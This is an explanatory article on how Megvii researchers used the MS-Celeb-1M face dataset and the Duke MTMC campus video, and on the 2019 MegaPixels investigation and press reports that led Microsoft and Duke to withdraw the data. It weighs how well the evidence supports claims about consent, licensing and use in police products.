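# Megvii's use of the MS-Celeb-1M and Duke MTMC datasets, and the 2019 MegaPixels investigation

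## How the two datasets were made and released, 2014 to 2016

In 2019 the researcher Adam Harvey, through his project MegaPixels, and the Financial Times showed that Chinese surveillance companies, including Megvii, had published research using two American image datasets. MS-Celeb-1M contained about ten million pictures of faces that Microsoft had collected from the web. Duke MTMC contained video of people walking across the campus of Duke University in North Carolina. The people in the images had not agreed to their collection or use, and several of the companies supplied face recognition to police in China. Microsoft and Duke both took their data offline that year.

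Megvii is a Chinese company that develops software for analysing images. It is often called Face++, the name of its face recognition platform. Megvii is one of five firms that provided Chinese police with face recognition software, according to a New York Times list repeated in *A Duke study recorded thousands of students’ faces*, a 2019 report in Duke's student newspaper, The Chronicle. *Microsoft Celeb* (Harvey, 2021) adds that Megvii announced a role in Xinjiang, the home region of the Uyghur minority. At a security fair there in 2017, the company presented itself as the technical support unit of a "Public Security Video Laboratory". Neither report establishes what data Megvii used to build the software it sold to police.

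### Training sets, benchmarks and three different tasks

Software of this kind learns from a training set, a large collection of pictures labeled with the right answers. Developers adjust the software until its output matches the labels, then test it on pictures that were not in the training set. If many research groups test their methods on the same pictures and score them by the same rule, they have a benchmark, and readers can compare results across papers. Both datasets were used for training and as benchmarks, so a mention alone in a company's paper does not show how the company used them. Its researchers may have cited a dataset as background, tested on it or trained on it, and a model trained on it may or may not have ended up in a product.

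Harvey objects that testing and training are hard to separate, because developers use test scores to decide what to change. He is right that the test pictures influence the finished model, but choosing between two versions of a model uses far less information from the pictures than training a model on them does.

The two datasets also served different tasks. Face recognition matches a face to a known person or to another picture of the same face. Person re-identification uses overall appearance, such as clothing and build, and needs neither a name nor a clear view of the face. Gou, Karanam and colleagues (2017) explain in *DukeMTMC4ReID* that a re-identification program takes a picture of someone from one camera and ranks the people seen by another, succeeding if the same person comes near the top. Multi-camera tracking is a broader task, which Ristani and Tomasi describe in *Features for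 Multi-Target Multi-Camera Tracking and Re-Identification* as determining "who is where at all times" from a set of video streams. A tracker has to follow people within each view and recognise them again after they cross a gap between cameras.

Microsoft built MS-Celeb-1M for face recognition. The Duke group built its dataset for tracking, and others soon adapted it for re-identification. In 2019 the press tended to call all of this facial recognition. Carlo Tomasi, the Duke computer scientist who supervised the campus project, objected in The Chronicle that he had never worked on facial recognition. His objection is fair regarding the purpose of the recording, but other researchers later took low-resolution faces from it for a face recognition dataset.

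Both projects were part of a longer search for realistic pictures, which Murgia (2019) traces in *Who's using your face?*, the Financial Times article on Harvey's work. In the 1990s the US defence department paid military personnel to pose in studios. By 2007 researchers thought systems built on such portraits would fail outside the studio, and a group at the University of Massachusetts, Amherst released a set of faces taken from news stories on the web. After that, search engines and photo-sharing sites became the usual source, and some groups filmed passers-by.

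### MS-Celeb-1M

In *MS-Celeb-1M*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2016) gave two reasons for building the dataset at Microsoft Research. First, the largest public training set then had about 500,000 images of 10,000 people, while companies such as Google trained privately on 100 million or more images. Second, existing systems mostly found similar-looking faces without determining whose they were. The group wanted a program that could identify Anne Hathaway in a photograph as the American actress rather than Shakespeare's wife of the same name.

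To build MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft researchers needed a list of people in which each entry was unambiguous. They took it from Freebase, a knowledge base that gives every person, place or thing its own key and a set of recorded facts. They picked out the entries for real people, ranked them by how often each appeared on the web, and kept the top million. They then retrieved about 100 images of each of the first 100,000 people from what they call "popular search engines" in their paper. Software found, cropped and aligned the face in each picture.

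Nobody checked the results by hand. Guo and colleagues argued that the collection was too large to label manually and that neural networks tolerate some wrong labels. Their illustration, a page of pictures of Steve Jobs, includes a composite of Jobs and the actor who played him.

Microsoft put the data online in stages in the spring of 2016 for a public contest. The download page, *Cropped face images*, lists 8,456,240 faces of 99,892 people, an average of 85 each. The familiar figure of ten million refers to the images that the searches returned, and the difference presumably consists of pictures in which the software found no usable face. Each record contained the face, the person's Freebase key, and the addresses of the image and of the page it came from. Anyone who downloaded the file could therefore identify each person and look up facts such as gender, which Guo and colleagues suggested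 doing to train a gender classifier.

The other 900,000 names came without pictures, and the rules of the contest gave entrants a reason to find some. Microsoft tested each program on people drawn from the whole list of a million, and kept most of their names secret. Sampling in proportion to fame would have left almost no obscure people in the test, so the group weighted each person by

f′ = f^(1/√5),

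where f is the number of web documents that mention the person. Someone with a million mentions is then about 170 times as likely to be picked as someone with ten, where plain proportion would make it 100,000 times. About a quarter of the test people came from the bottom 90% of the list. The score was coverage, the share of test images on which the program ventured an answer, at a setting where at least 95% of its answers were correct. Microsoft's own baseline program reached 72.8% on randomly chosen images and 44.2% on hard ones.

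The supplied pictures covered only about 75% of the people in the test, so teams had to collect their own to cover more, which Guo and colleagues encouraged. According to Harvey, one group at a laboratory that the Chinese company SenseTime ran jointly with the Chinese University of Hong Kong searched for the names on the list and added about 7 million images of 285,000 more people. So even if Microsoft's files had no pictures of someone among the 900,000, others might have collected some.

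Microsoft's *Cropped face images* limits the data to "non-commercial research purpose only" and requires users to accept a licence agreement before downloading. It also offers to remove any celebrity who gets in touch and asks not to be included, though this helped only people who knew they were in the dataset. The team list on Microsoft's contest page, *MS-Celeb-1M* (2016), includes Beijing Faceall Technology, so a business could evidently take part as long as its work counted as research.

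Many of the people in MS-Celeb-1M had little reason to suspect they were in it. The paper required only that a person "have/had public attentions", and more than 90% of the million people listed appeared in fewer than 30 web documents. Harvey found that most of the people with pictures were American and British actors, but a search for the word "journalist" in their biographies also turned up 798 people and 69,219 images. The artist Ai Weiwei had 220 images, the security expert Bruce Schneier 107, the film-maker Laura Poitras 104 and the Saudi women's rights activist Manal al-Sharif 101. Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote *Surveillance Capitalism*, Julie Brill, a former member of the US Federal Trade Commission, and the digital rights activist Jillian York were listed by name, without pictures. The pictures of herself that York described to Murgia came from a different collection, made for a US intelligence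 research agency. The technology writer Adam Greenfield did find that he was in Microsoft's collection.

The terms on which Microsoft took the pictures are less clear than the press coverage suggests. A Financial Times report of June 2019, which The Irish Times ran as *Microsoft quietly deletes largest public face recognition data set*, said that the images came from the web under a Creative Commons licence, a standard permission to reuse a work, and that Microsoft had not asked the people in them for consent. Microsoft's paper never mentions Creative Commons. It describes collecting pictures from search engines but no step for selecting them by licence. On licensing, it says only that choosing celebrities made it easier to redistribute images "under certain licenses".

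Another of the contest's pages, *Recognizing One Million Celebrities*, offers the whole images at reduced size "due to legal requirement", which would be an odd precaution if every photographer had already permitted copying. The Creative Commons account is therefore doubtful for this dataset, though some of the pictures may well have carried such a licence. Even a Creative Commons licence would not have answered the complaint about consent, since the permission comes from whoever owns the photograph and not from the person in it.

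### Duke MTMC

The Duke footage was recorded on an afternoon in March 2014, two years before Microsoft's release. Ristani, Solera and colleagues (2016), in *Performance Measures and a Data Set for Multi-Target, Multi-Camera Tracking*, report using eight fixed cameras to film the campus between lectures, when the paths were busiest. Harvey (2021), in *Duke MTMC Dataset*, infers from the timestamps that filming began shortly after four o'clock on 14 March, but calls this likely, not confirmed. Each camera recorded 85 minutes of high-definition (1080p) video at 60 frames a second. The total is about 2.4 million frames, consistent with the paper's "more than 2 million", and a little over 11 hours of video, which does not match the 14 hours given on Harvey's page.

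Five people then spent a year marking where each passer-by stood. They entered nearly 100,000 points by hand, and software filled in the frames between. The resulting dataset was much larger than any earlier one of its kind. The largest earlier multi-camera dataset in the paper's comparison has 255 people, and many of the earlier datasets used actors or a script. People on the Duke paths carried umbrellas, pushed bicycles, blocked one another from view and lingered in the blind spots between cameras, which made the video a good test.

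Ristani and colleagues also proposed a way of scoring trackers, and their example was airport security following a suspect. Older scores counted how often a tracker switched a person's label. The new one counts for how long it has the right person. It first pairs each real person with a single computed identity, in whatever way flatters the tracker most, and then computes

IDF1 = 2·IDTP / (2·IDTP + IDFP + IDFN).

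IDTP is the number of detections, counted frame by frame, with the correct identity, IDFP is the number of computed detections that match no one correctly, and IDFN is the number of true detections that the tracker missed or mislabelled. A perfect tracker scores 100%. Duke's own tracker scored about 43% across all eight cameras.

The paper names "sports, security, or surveillance" as uses for such a measure. In 2019, however, Tomasi described the research to The Chronicle as the analysis of moving objects, "whether they are people, cars, fish or other", which may be how he saw the mathematics.

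People who crossed the recording area had one form of notice. In a letter of apology, *Video analysis research at Duke* (The Chronicle, 2019), Tomasi wrote that the group had put posters at every entrance to the area, describing the research and giving an email address and telephone number for anyone who wanted their data erased. Nobody asked for their data to be erased. Ergys Ristani, the paper's first author, told the Financial Times much the same, but Murgia could not tell from the footage whether the students had seen the posters or knew that cameras were running. The lack of requests is weak evidence of consent, because a student on the way to a lecture had to notice a poster, read it, and write or telephone afterwards to object. Harvey points out that the cameras also recorded students going into the university chapel.

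The US Army Research Office and the National Science Foundation supported the work. Ristani and colleagues acknowledge the grants for the project as a whole and don't state which, if any, paid for the filming. In 2016 the group put the videos on a public website where anyone could download them, although the university's institutional review board (IRB), the committee that approves research on human subjects, had agreed to narrower terms. The dataset's licence is unclear. Captions in The Chronicle cite an Open Data Commons Attribution License, which permits reuse with credit, but they appear under graphics that MegaPixels supplied and may describe only those graphics.

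Accounts of Duke MTMC also disagree on how many people it contains, mostly because some count everyone labelled and others count only the people in the published labels. Ristani and colleagues filmed and labelled 2,834 people, which their abstract gives as "more than 2,700". They withheld some of the labels for use in benchmark testing. Gou and colleagues explain that by 2017 only the labels for a 50-minute training portion were public, and they counted 1,852 people in it. *Unlabeled Samples Generated by GAN Improve the Person Re-identification Baseline in vitro* (2017) introduced DukeMTMC-reID, a set of cropped pedestrian images from the same video, with 1,812 people: 1,404 who appeared on more than one camera and 408 who appeared on only one. Harvey also found 1,812 people in the label file, noted that Duke's researchers usually said 2,000, and used that as a round number.

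## What Megvii's researchers did with the data, 2017 and 2018

Megvii's researchers used both the Duke video and DukeMTMC-reID, the cropped pedestrian images that another group had made from it. In *Duke MTMC Dataset*, Harvey lists three items from the company: slides from November 2017, a tracking report from December 2017, and a 2018 paper on a network called SCPNet. The tracking report is the most informative because it describes a complete system running on the campus footage.

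### Tracking people across the campus

*Multi-Target, Multi-Camera Tracking by Hierarchical Clustering* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2017) describes a system for tracking each pedestrian across all eight camera views. All four researchers worked at Megvii. They had 50 minutes of labelled video for developing the system and 35 minutes for testing it. The test video was split into an easy part and a more crowded hard part, and the benchmark's website scored the results.

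The system first finds the people in each frame using Faster R-CNN, a standard detection program that picks out regions that might contain something and then sorts them into person and background. Megvii trained its detector on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, and on "some other private datasets" that the researchers do not describe. They did not adjust it to the Duke footage, although they thought that doing so would "definitely improve the overall performance". They also posted eight text files online recording where the detector had found a person in each frame.

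Next, a re-identification network turns the picture in each box into a list of numbers, called a feature, that describes the person's appearance. Chi Zhang (2017), in *Person Re-Identification*, the slides on Harvey's list, explains how such networks learn. In one common method, the network compares three pictures at a time, A and A′ of one person and B of somebody else, and training adjusts it until

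d(A, A′) + α < d(A, B),

where d is the distance between two features and α is a safety margin. A network trained in this way can compare people it has never seen before, which is what a tracking system needs. It does not hold a list of the Duke students. Their pictures helped to teach it how one person's appearance changes from camera to camera.

For this step Megvii trained on seven public datasets, including DukeMTMC-reID. The design follows the method in *AlignedReID* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2017), another Megvii paper published a month earlier, in which the network learns to describe the whole figure together with its parts. The tracking group built a large and a small version. On DukeMTMC-reID the large version ranked the right person first 81.9% of the time and the small one 78.9%, but the small one tracked people just as well.

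The system then joins the boxes into short tracks. It links two boxes in neighbouring frames only if the area they share is at least half the area they cover together, and it prefers pairs with similar features. A matching algorithm finds the best set of links for the whole frame, and the system discards any unmatched box as a false alarm. It next merges short tracks within each camera, starting with the most similar and ruling out any merger that would mean the person had moved too fast.

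Finally, the system merges tracks from different cameras. It averages the features along each track, so that a few bad frames matter less, and measures the distance between every pair of tracks. It refines these distances by a procedure called re-ranking, which added 2 to 3 percentage points to the score on the development video. Then it uses the hierarchical clustering named in the paper's title, merging the closest pair, then the next closest, and so on until the remaining tracks are too far apart. The time gap between two merged tracks must be under a minute, and nobody can be in two views at once, except for three pairs of cameras whose views overlap.

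So the researchers trained the re-identification network, but not the detector, on images from Duke. The Duke data was also the source of the list of overlapping cameras and the one-minute limit, which the researchers took from statistics on the labelled video. Those two rules would be useless at another site, but the trained network could be run on pictures from anywhere, though perhaps not very well.

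The researchers report their results in IDF1, the Duke group's own score, which is also the harmonic mean of two simpler measures. Identity precision (IDP) is the share of the tracker's detections that carry the right identity, and identity recall (IDR) is the share of the true detections to which the tracker gave the right identity:

IDF1 = 2 · IDP · IDR / (IDP + IDR).

On the easy test, Megvii's system had a precision of 85.2% and a recall of 81.2%. Its overall score, the harmonic mean of the two, was 83.2%, compared with 82.0% for the next-best method, DeepCC. On the hard test, Megvii scored 74.0% and DeepCC 68.5%. Megvii's precision fell only slightly, to 81.4%, but its recall fell to 67.8%, meaning the system gave the wrong identity or none to about a third of the true detections.

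Those figures depend partly on Megvii's own detector. With the detections the benchmark supplied to everyone, the system scored 74.4% and 65.6%, while the best competing entries scored 65.4% and 50.9%. This is the fairer comparison of the tracking itself, and Megvii's lead is much larger in it. Zhang and colleagues attribute their bigger advantage on the hard test to the re-identification features, which were trained partly on Duke images. Most of the remaining failures involved different people who looked alike.

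The researchers write little about what the system was for. Their introduction mentions "video surveillance, sports analysis and many other fields", which is close to what the Duke group had written about its own scoring method. The system worked on recorded video, but they expected they could make it run nearly live without losing much accuracy.

### Pedestrians who are partly hidden

The slides show more clearly why a face recognition company would work on re-identification. According to Zhang, face recognition needs a face of at least about 32 by 32 pixels, turned no more than 30 degrees to either side, with little covering it. Few pedestrians on a street camera meet those conditions. Zhang's list of applications for re-identification includes tracking across multiple cameras and "searching a person in a set of videos". Duke does not appear in the first 33 slides, which cover the task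 and the training methods, so Harvey's listing must be based on later ones.

Street cameras also record many people partly hidden by a car or a wall. *SCPNet* (Fan, Luo and colleagues, 2018), a paper from Megvii, Zhejiang University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, presents a network designed for this problem. During training, the network divides a picture of a person into four horizontal strips and describes each one. It also describes the whole person, and training pushes each quarter of that description to match the description of one strip. If something hides the legs, the system can compare people by the other quarters.

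Fan and colleagues trained a single network on DukeMTMC-reID and three other pedestrian datasets. They used Duke images of 702 people for training and of another 702 for testing. The network ranked the right person first for 84.8% of the Duke test pictures.

In the researchers' other experiments, the same design scored 80.3% on the Duke test when trained on Duke alone, but only 41.6% when trained on a different dataset, CUHK-SYSU. A network can evidently do badly on pictures from cameras that were not represented in its training data, so one trained only on Duke would probably have tracked people poorly in a Chinese city. The Duke pictures may still have helped when combined with other data. Accuracy on Market-1501, a dataset filmed outside a supermarket, rose from 91.2% to 94.1% when the researchers added Duke and the two other datasets to the training, though their figures do not show how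 much of that gain came from Duke.

The results for partly hidden people also suggest that the data was valuable. The network scored 68.3% and 84.9% on two test sets it had not trained on, compared with 43.0% and 54.6% for the best earlier methods. But a version without the new technique already reached 60.0% and 78.2%. Fan and colleagues called this surprising, and concluded that developers can train a system for hidden pedestrians on ordinary full-length pictures, which are easier to collect. They promised to release the trained network, so anyone who downloaded it would also get whatever it had learned from the Duke pictures.

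### MS-Celeb-1M in the face recognition papers

In *Microsoft Celeb*, Harvey correctly cites a Megvii paper, *GridFace* (Zhou, Cao and Sun, 2018), as an explicit use of Microsoft's images. The three researchers trained their main models on the Social Network Face Dataset, or SNFace, a collection of about 10 million photographs of 200,000 people from social networks. They first mention MS-Celeb-1M when they describe their tests on public benchmarks, where they introduce two further models trained on it.

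GridFace deals with faces seen at an angle. One network lays an eight-by-eight grid over the picture and warps each cell so that the face appears to look straight ahead. Another network turns the straightened face into a feature and learns from sets of three pictures by the rule given above. The labels in MS-Celeb-1M only had to show which pictures belonged to the same person, so the names were unnecessary.

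Zhou and colleagues compared a plain network with GridFace on both training sets. Some of their results, in percent, were:

| Test | MS-Celeb-1M, plain | MS-Celeb-1M, GridFace | SNFace, plain | SNFace, GridFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of news photographs (LFW) | 99.05 | 99.68 | 99.15 | 99.70 |
| Pairs of video clips (YTF) | 93.4 | 95.2 | 94.0 | 95.6 |
| Faces in full profile (Multi-PIE) | 44.3 | 62.0 | 65.5 | 75.4 |
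| Sets of images, at 1 false match in 1,000 (IJB-A) | 68.5 | 82.3 | 71.3 | 83.9 |

The models trained on SNFace did better in every row, by a wide margin on faces in profile. So Megvii had a private collection with about twice as many people as Microsoft had supplied pictures for, and it worked at least as well. The most likely reason its researchers also used MS-Celeb-1M is that other groups had it and could compare their results. Zhou and colleagues do not name the social networks or mention permission from the people in the photographs. They also do not offer SNFace for download, so outsiders cannot search it for names as Harvey searched Microsoft's files.

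Researchers from Megvii and three universities also trained on MS-Celeb-1M for a later paper, *Circle Loss* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2020). They removed faulty pictures and people with three or fewer images, which left 3.6 million images of 79,900 people. *Circle Loss* proposes a new training rule. Suppose the network gives two pictures of the same person a similarity of 0.8, where 1 means identical, and gives two pictures of different people the same score. Older rules correct both scores equally. The new rule corrects the second score more strongly because it is much further from where it should be.

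The paper dates from February 2020, the year after Microsoft withdrew the data. Unless the group had finished training before the withdrawal, Megvii's researchers or their partners were still using a copy.

### The images sent to Face++

MS-Celeb-1M images also reached Megvii through researchers at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and a Canon company in Beijing, who used Megvii's online service, Face++. Customers can send Face++ pictures of faces and receive an analysis, which in 2018 could include an estimate of race. In *Racial Faces in-the-Wild*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2018) used the service to build a test of whether face recognition works less well for some races than for others. They drew four groups from MS-Celeb-1M and called them Caucasian, Asian, Indian and African. Each had about 3,000 people and 10,000 images.

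Wang and colleagues used race estimates from Face++ to select people for only the Caucasian and African groups, although Harvey writes that the estimates were used for all four. They picked the Asian and Indian groups by the nationality recorded in Freebase, the knowledge base behind Microsoft's list. They kept a person only if Face++ assigned most of that person's pictures to the same race, and they checked some of the doubtful cases by eye.

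The correction barely changes whose pictures Megvii received. Wang and colleagues also used Face++ to measure age, gender and head angle across the four groups. They then tested its face recognition on difficult pairs of pictures, alongside services from Microsoft, Baidu and Amazon. Face++ was the most accurate of the four services for every group, with accuracy ranging from 93.9% for Caucasian faces down to 87.5% for African faces.

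Harvey infers from the uploads and from GridFace that it is "highly likely" that Megvii has a "biometric faceprint" of everyone in the dataset. The uploads support this only weakly. The finished test set has about 40,000 images, less than half a percent of the roughly ten million that Microsoft collected. Wang and colleagues must have sent Face++ other images that they then rejected, but they do not say how many. Harvey offers no evidence that Face++ kept the images it received.

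GridFace is much better evidence, because training a network on pictures requires access to them. Megvii's researchers therefore had at least a large part of MS-Celeb-1M by 2018. But a faceprint, meaning a stored description that the company could search against to find a person, is more than a training picture. Harvey's claim that Megvii made and kept a faceprint for each person is still an inference.

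### From papers to products

The tracking report, *SCPNet* and *GridFace* do not name any product that uses the researchers' models. An earlier Megvii paper suggests that a successful research model did not necessarily go on sale. For *Naive-Deep Face Recognition* (2015), Zhou, Cao and Yin started with five million pictures of about 20,000 celebrities, which the company had collected from the web before MS-Celeb-1M existed. They trained their system on the 10,000 people with the most pictures, because adding people with only a few made it less accurate. The system scored 99.5% on LFW, the set of news photographs from Amherst, and beat human performance. In a test that imitated a security check of Chinese citizens, however, it recognised only 66% of the genuine matches at a setting that allowed one false match in 100,000. That was too few for the company's purposes.

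The 2015 group blamed the data, because celebrities on the web tend to be young, smiling and made up, whereas the security test included pictures of the same person at different ages. They thought web pictures were only a starting point and that a working system needed data from the setting where people would use it. If Megvii followed this advice, it could have trained a product first on web faces and then on very different pictures, and a buyer would have had no way to tell which web faces it had used.

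Testing Face++ does not show what data it was trained on either. To keep their test fair, Wang and colleagues removed people who also appeared in two widely used public training sets. They could not do the same for the commercial services, whose training data they did not have. Face++ may have scored well because it was good at recognising people who were not in its training data, or partly because it had been trained on some of the people in the test.

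A dataset can also affect a product that wasn't trained on any of its images. Megvii's tracking group learned from the Duke footage that a small, fast network could track people as well as a large one. The company could have applied that finding to a commercial system trained entirely on other pictures. This supports Harvey's point about testing, but it is a weaker claim than saying that the software police used was trained on pictures of Duke students.

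Microsoft's terms allowed its images to be used only for non-commercial research. The GridFace results suggest that Megvii could have kept those images out of its face recognition products, without losing accuracy, by training the models it sold on SNFace instead. These papers do not include the training records that would show whether it did.

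## The MegaPixels findings and the withdrawal of the datasets in 2019

Megvii's researchers disclosed their use of the American images in the tracking report, *SCPNet* and *GridFace*, but mostly specialists read such papers. Harvey gathered thousands of similar papers and sorted them by dataset so that outsiders could see who had used each one.

Harvey is an American technologist based in Berlin. He studied engineering and photojournalism. According to Murgia, he then photographed private events in New York, and it bothered him that people could not get a picture offline once someone had posted it. He began investigating face datasets in 2010. For an early project, CV Dazzle, he designed make-up and hairstyles that hide a face from recognition software. His collaborator Jules LaPlace is a programmer and artist who, according to Node Forum's *Jules LaPlace*, builds collaborative art-making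 software for the web.

MegaPixels started as an art installation in 2017. According to the project's own history, quoted in beSpacific's *MegaPixels*, it expanded to cover pedestrian datasets in 2018 for an Austrian arts festival, and its first pages on individual datasets went online in April 2019. By then Harvey had collected more than 300 face datasets and about 5,000 papers citing them. He relaunched the project as Exposing.ai in January 2021 and added a search engine that lets people check whether their Flickr photographs ended up in a dataset (Harvey, 2021, *About*), though it cannot help people filmed at Duke.

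### How MegaPixels counted users

*Origins and Endpoints of Image Training Datasets Created "In the Wild"* (Harvey, 2021) describes the method. Harvey starts from the paper that introduced a dataset and uses the academic search engine Semantic Scholar to collect later papers that cite it. He then reads each one to decide whether the research would have required downloading the data. He counts papers that used the images for training or testing. He excludes papers that only mention the dataset, as well as those that used a model somebody else trained on the images, because their authors may never have had the images themselves. He places each remaining paper on a map at its authors' institutions and reads it again to see what kind of organisation they worked for.

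A "verified citation" in MegaPixels is much better evidence of use than an ordinary citation, because Harvey checked that the group had used the data. But the count of these citations doesn't separate training from testing, and it contains no information about products.

For Duke MTMC, The Chronicle reported 143 verified citations from China, or 47.8% of the world total, and 57 from the United States. The implied total is

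143 / 0.478 ≈ 299.

The United States then accounts for 19%, and all other countries together for the remaining 99 citations, about a third.

Some of these 299 papers may be counted more than once. In *Duke MTMC Dataset*, Harvey lists one paper under both the Chinese company CloudWalk and IBM, and another under both University College London and a Chinese military university. If he counted in the same way, a joint paper appears once for each country. He also included papers that used derivative datasets. *SCPNet* is on his list although it used DukeMTMC-reID for training, so a group could appear on the map without having downloaded the campus video.

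The Chronicle concluded that the data was "especially popular in China", but that does not follow from the percentage alone. If Chinese groups wrote about half of all papers on re-identification in those years, they were no more likely than other groups to use Duke's data. Harvey writes that companies in China used it for reasons "technically no different" from those in the United States and Europe, and his list of Western users includes Microsoft, IBM and the US Department of Homeland Security. He found a similar pattern in face datasets. In *Transnational Flows of Face Recognition Image Training Data* (2019), a study for the Munich Security Conference, he counted 24 million images, mostly from American search engines and Flickr, in 30 datasets, and found that most of the research citations came from China.

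The method's main weakness is that it finds only users who publish. Murgia describes a dataset of about 1,700 students whom researchers at the University of Colorado, Colorado Springs had photographed without their knowledge. At least four private companies in Europe, China and the United States had downloaded it, and none of them seemed to have published any work with it. In *Origins and Endpoints*, Harvey writes that the New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill learned through a public records request that the Turkish and Danish police had used MegaFace, a large dataset of faces from Flickr. Megvii appears in MegaPixels because its researchers published papers, and a company that used the same images without publishing would be missing. The map is therefore a poor guide to which companies used the data most.

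The locations are approximate too, as Harvey acknowledges, because he takes them from the affiliations that authors give. An affiliation also does not show that a company put anything into use. In each case, Harvey verified only that a research group had used the data for a paper, though he calls his maps "information supply chains" and the users "endpoints", terms that suggest finished goods reaching a customer.

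### The reports of April to June 2019

The Financial Times published its reports over two months and connected Megvii with the datasets only in the last one. The first appeared on 10 April, and The Irish Times ran it as *Microsoft worked with Chinese military university on AI*. Microsoft researchers in Beijing had written three papers in 2018 with academics at the National University of Defense Technology, which the Chinese military controls. One paper described how to reconstruct a person's surroundings by analysing the face. Microsoft replied that its research complied with US and local laws and that it published the work so that everyone could benefit. The report mentioned neither dataset. However, Harvey writes in *Microsoft Celeb* that the report drew on his findings and that a paper by researchers from the two institutions, apparently the one about faces, used MS-Celeb-1M.

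Murgia's long article followed on 19 April, the week MegaPixels opened to the public. She reported that 96 institutions had cited the Duke dataset and briefly mentioned Microsoft's collection, in which Adam Greenfield had found himself. She named SenseTime and Hikvision among the Chinese companies, but not Megvii.

Duke closed the dataset's website six days later, on 25 April. The date of Microsoft's removal is less clear. The Financial Times wrote in June that Microsoft had acted "days after" the newspaper reported on companies' use of the data. Roberts (2019) also put the removal in April in a Fortune article, *Microsoft Removes Face Recognition Photos Amid Privacy Controversy*, but he was summarising the Financial Times. Harvey gives April in one part of *Microsoft Celeb* and May in another, and he recorded the site as gone and its download links as dead on 28 May.

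"May" is most likely when Harvey added his note. He put the same month on his note about Duke's closure, which the university dates to 25 April. Microsoft therefore probably removed its site in late April, and had certainly done so by 28 May.

Stanford University withdrew a third dataset in the same period. Brainwash, named after a café in San Francisco, contained 11,917 images of customers taken from the café's livestream. A Stanford researcher had used the images to build software that detects heads. Harvey had found that papers from the same Chinese military university used the dataset. Stanford told the Financial Times that it had removed the data at the request of one of the original study's authors, but Harvey notes that the university did not apologise.

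On 6 June the Financial Times reported Microsoft's removal and, for the first time in this series, named Megvii. The version in The Irish Times listed IBM, Panasonic, Alibaba, Nvidia, Hitachi, SenseTime and Megvii as users of MS-Celeb-1M "according to citations in AI papers". Its opening sentence made the stronger claim that companies such as SenseTime and Megvii had used the data to train face recognition systems. That claim was true of Megvii's research models, as *GridFace* shows.

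Later writers sometimes left out where the claim came from. Roberts kept the words about citations, but The Dispatch's *Microsoft, China, and the Future of Artificial Intelligence* describes Megvii as a company that supplies officials in Xinjiang and "reportedly trained its facial recognition software with a public Microsoft database". Most readers would take this to mean the software that those officials used, but the Financial Times had offered no evidence that Megvii trained that software on the database.

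### Microsoft's explanations and European law

Microsoft told the Financial Times that the site was for academic purposes and that an employee who had since left the company had run it. It also said that it had retired the site "because the research challenge is over".

The two explanations are compatible, since a contest website could easily stay online by accident after its manager left, but they don't explain the timing. Harvey records Microsoft contests using the data in 2016 and 2017, so the site had apparently stayed online for more than a year after the last one, and it disappeared soon after the newspaper's reports. The publicity very likely contributed to its removal. Calling the site academic is also only partly right, since a Beijing company, OrionStar, won the 2017 contest.

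Michael Veale, a technology policy researcher at the Alan Turing Institute in London, suggested a legal reason for Microsoft's withdrawal of its dataset. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) had taken effect in May 2018, and Microsoft had continued to distribute the faces afterwards. Article 9 prohibits processing especially sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify a person uniquely, unless an exception applies. One exception is explicit consent, which Microsoft had not sought. Another covers data that people have clearly made public themselves, and Veale doubted that the people in the dataset had done that with their faces. He thought Microsoft's lawyers had probably raised the problem. Microsoft said it was not aware of any GDPR implications.

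Veale's argument is plausible, but it was an outsider's guess about Microsoft's motives. It is more convincing for a writer whose picture somebody else posted than for an actor posing at a premiere, and the dataset contained many actors. The files also may not have been biometric data. Under the regulation's preamble, a photograph counts as biometric data only when someone processes it by technical means that allow unique identification. Microsoft's software had cropped and aligned each face and attached the person's key, which arguably only prepared the pictures for such processing.

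The newspaper's examples don't fit the argument well. It named the journalists Kim Zetter and Adrian Chen, along with Zuboff and Brill, to show that the collection reached beyond celebrities, but all four appear on Harvey's list by name only. A name is personal data but not biometric data, so Veale's objection would apply only to anyone who later collected pictures of their faces. The objection applies more directly in the case of people such as Poitras and Schneier, whose pictures Microsoft distributed.

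Veale also thought Microsoft's position was worse because the dataset had moved from pure research to "something that products are being built with". The Financial Times supported this claim with papers by company researchers but did not identify a product built with the dataset.

### Duke's review and Tomasi's apology

Duke gave a more specific reason for withdrawing its dataset. Michael Schoenfeld, the university's vice president for public affairs, told The Chronicle that press reports had led the institutional review board to investigate. The board had approved a study in a "defined indoor space", with data available to other researchers only on request. Tomasi's group had filmed outdoors and put the videos on a public website. Schoenfeld called this a "significant deviation from the approved protocol".

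Ergys Ristani had told Murgia in April that the board had approved the work. The board had approved a study, but the group carried out a different one.

In his letter to The Chronicle, Tomasi accepted both findings. He wrote that he had believed he was following the board's guidance, that he had failed to consult it "at critical junctures", and that the board was not to blame. He apologised to everyone recorded and to the university. He denied any work on face recognition and wrote that his group had no interest in identifying people. The closest it had come, he wrote, was a method for protecting sensitive personal information from surveillance cameras.

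In *Origins and Endpoints*, Harvey describes the letter as an admission that the dataset violated Duke's ethics standards. Tomasi admitted only that he had departed from the approved plan in two respects. Neither the letter nor the board's findings, as Schoenfeld described them, address whether a university should produce data for surveillance research or give it to companies like Megvii. If the group had filmed in a corridor and sent the videos to anyone with a plausible research purpose, it would have complied with the plan, and Megvii's researchers might still have received a copy.

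The rule on access would have made some difference, though. Schoenfeld said that Duke had "no way of knowing" how people had used the data while it was online. If researchers had needed to apply, Duke would at least have had a list of recipients and a chance to refuse applicants. The Colorado group did require anyone who wanted its student photographs to apply. Its leader, Terry Boult, told Murgia that he accepted company researchers as long as they published, but the four companies that downloaded the pictures apparently never published.

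### Megvii, the police and Xinjiang

Panasonic and Hitachi were on the same list of users as Megvii but attracted little attention. Megvii mattered more because of its customers. In 2018 KUNM, a public radio station in New Mexico, reported that the company sold its technology to police bureaus across China under "Sharp Eyes", a plan to join existing security cameras into one national network. In 2019 the South China Morning Post's *Rising Chinese AI star Megvii gets caught in the US-China tech war* reported that the Ministry of Public Security had caught over 5,000 fugitives since 2016 with help from Megvii's technology. Alibaba, which owned the newspaper, had invested in Megvii, so the newspaper had no obvious reason to exaggerate Megvii's police work.

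The New York Times report listing Megvii among five suppliers of police software came out on 14 April 2019, between the two Financial Times articles. Megvii replied that it focused on "commercial not political solutions" and was not concerned with monitoring groups, according to the extract in Best Practice AI's *Government & Public Sector*.

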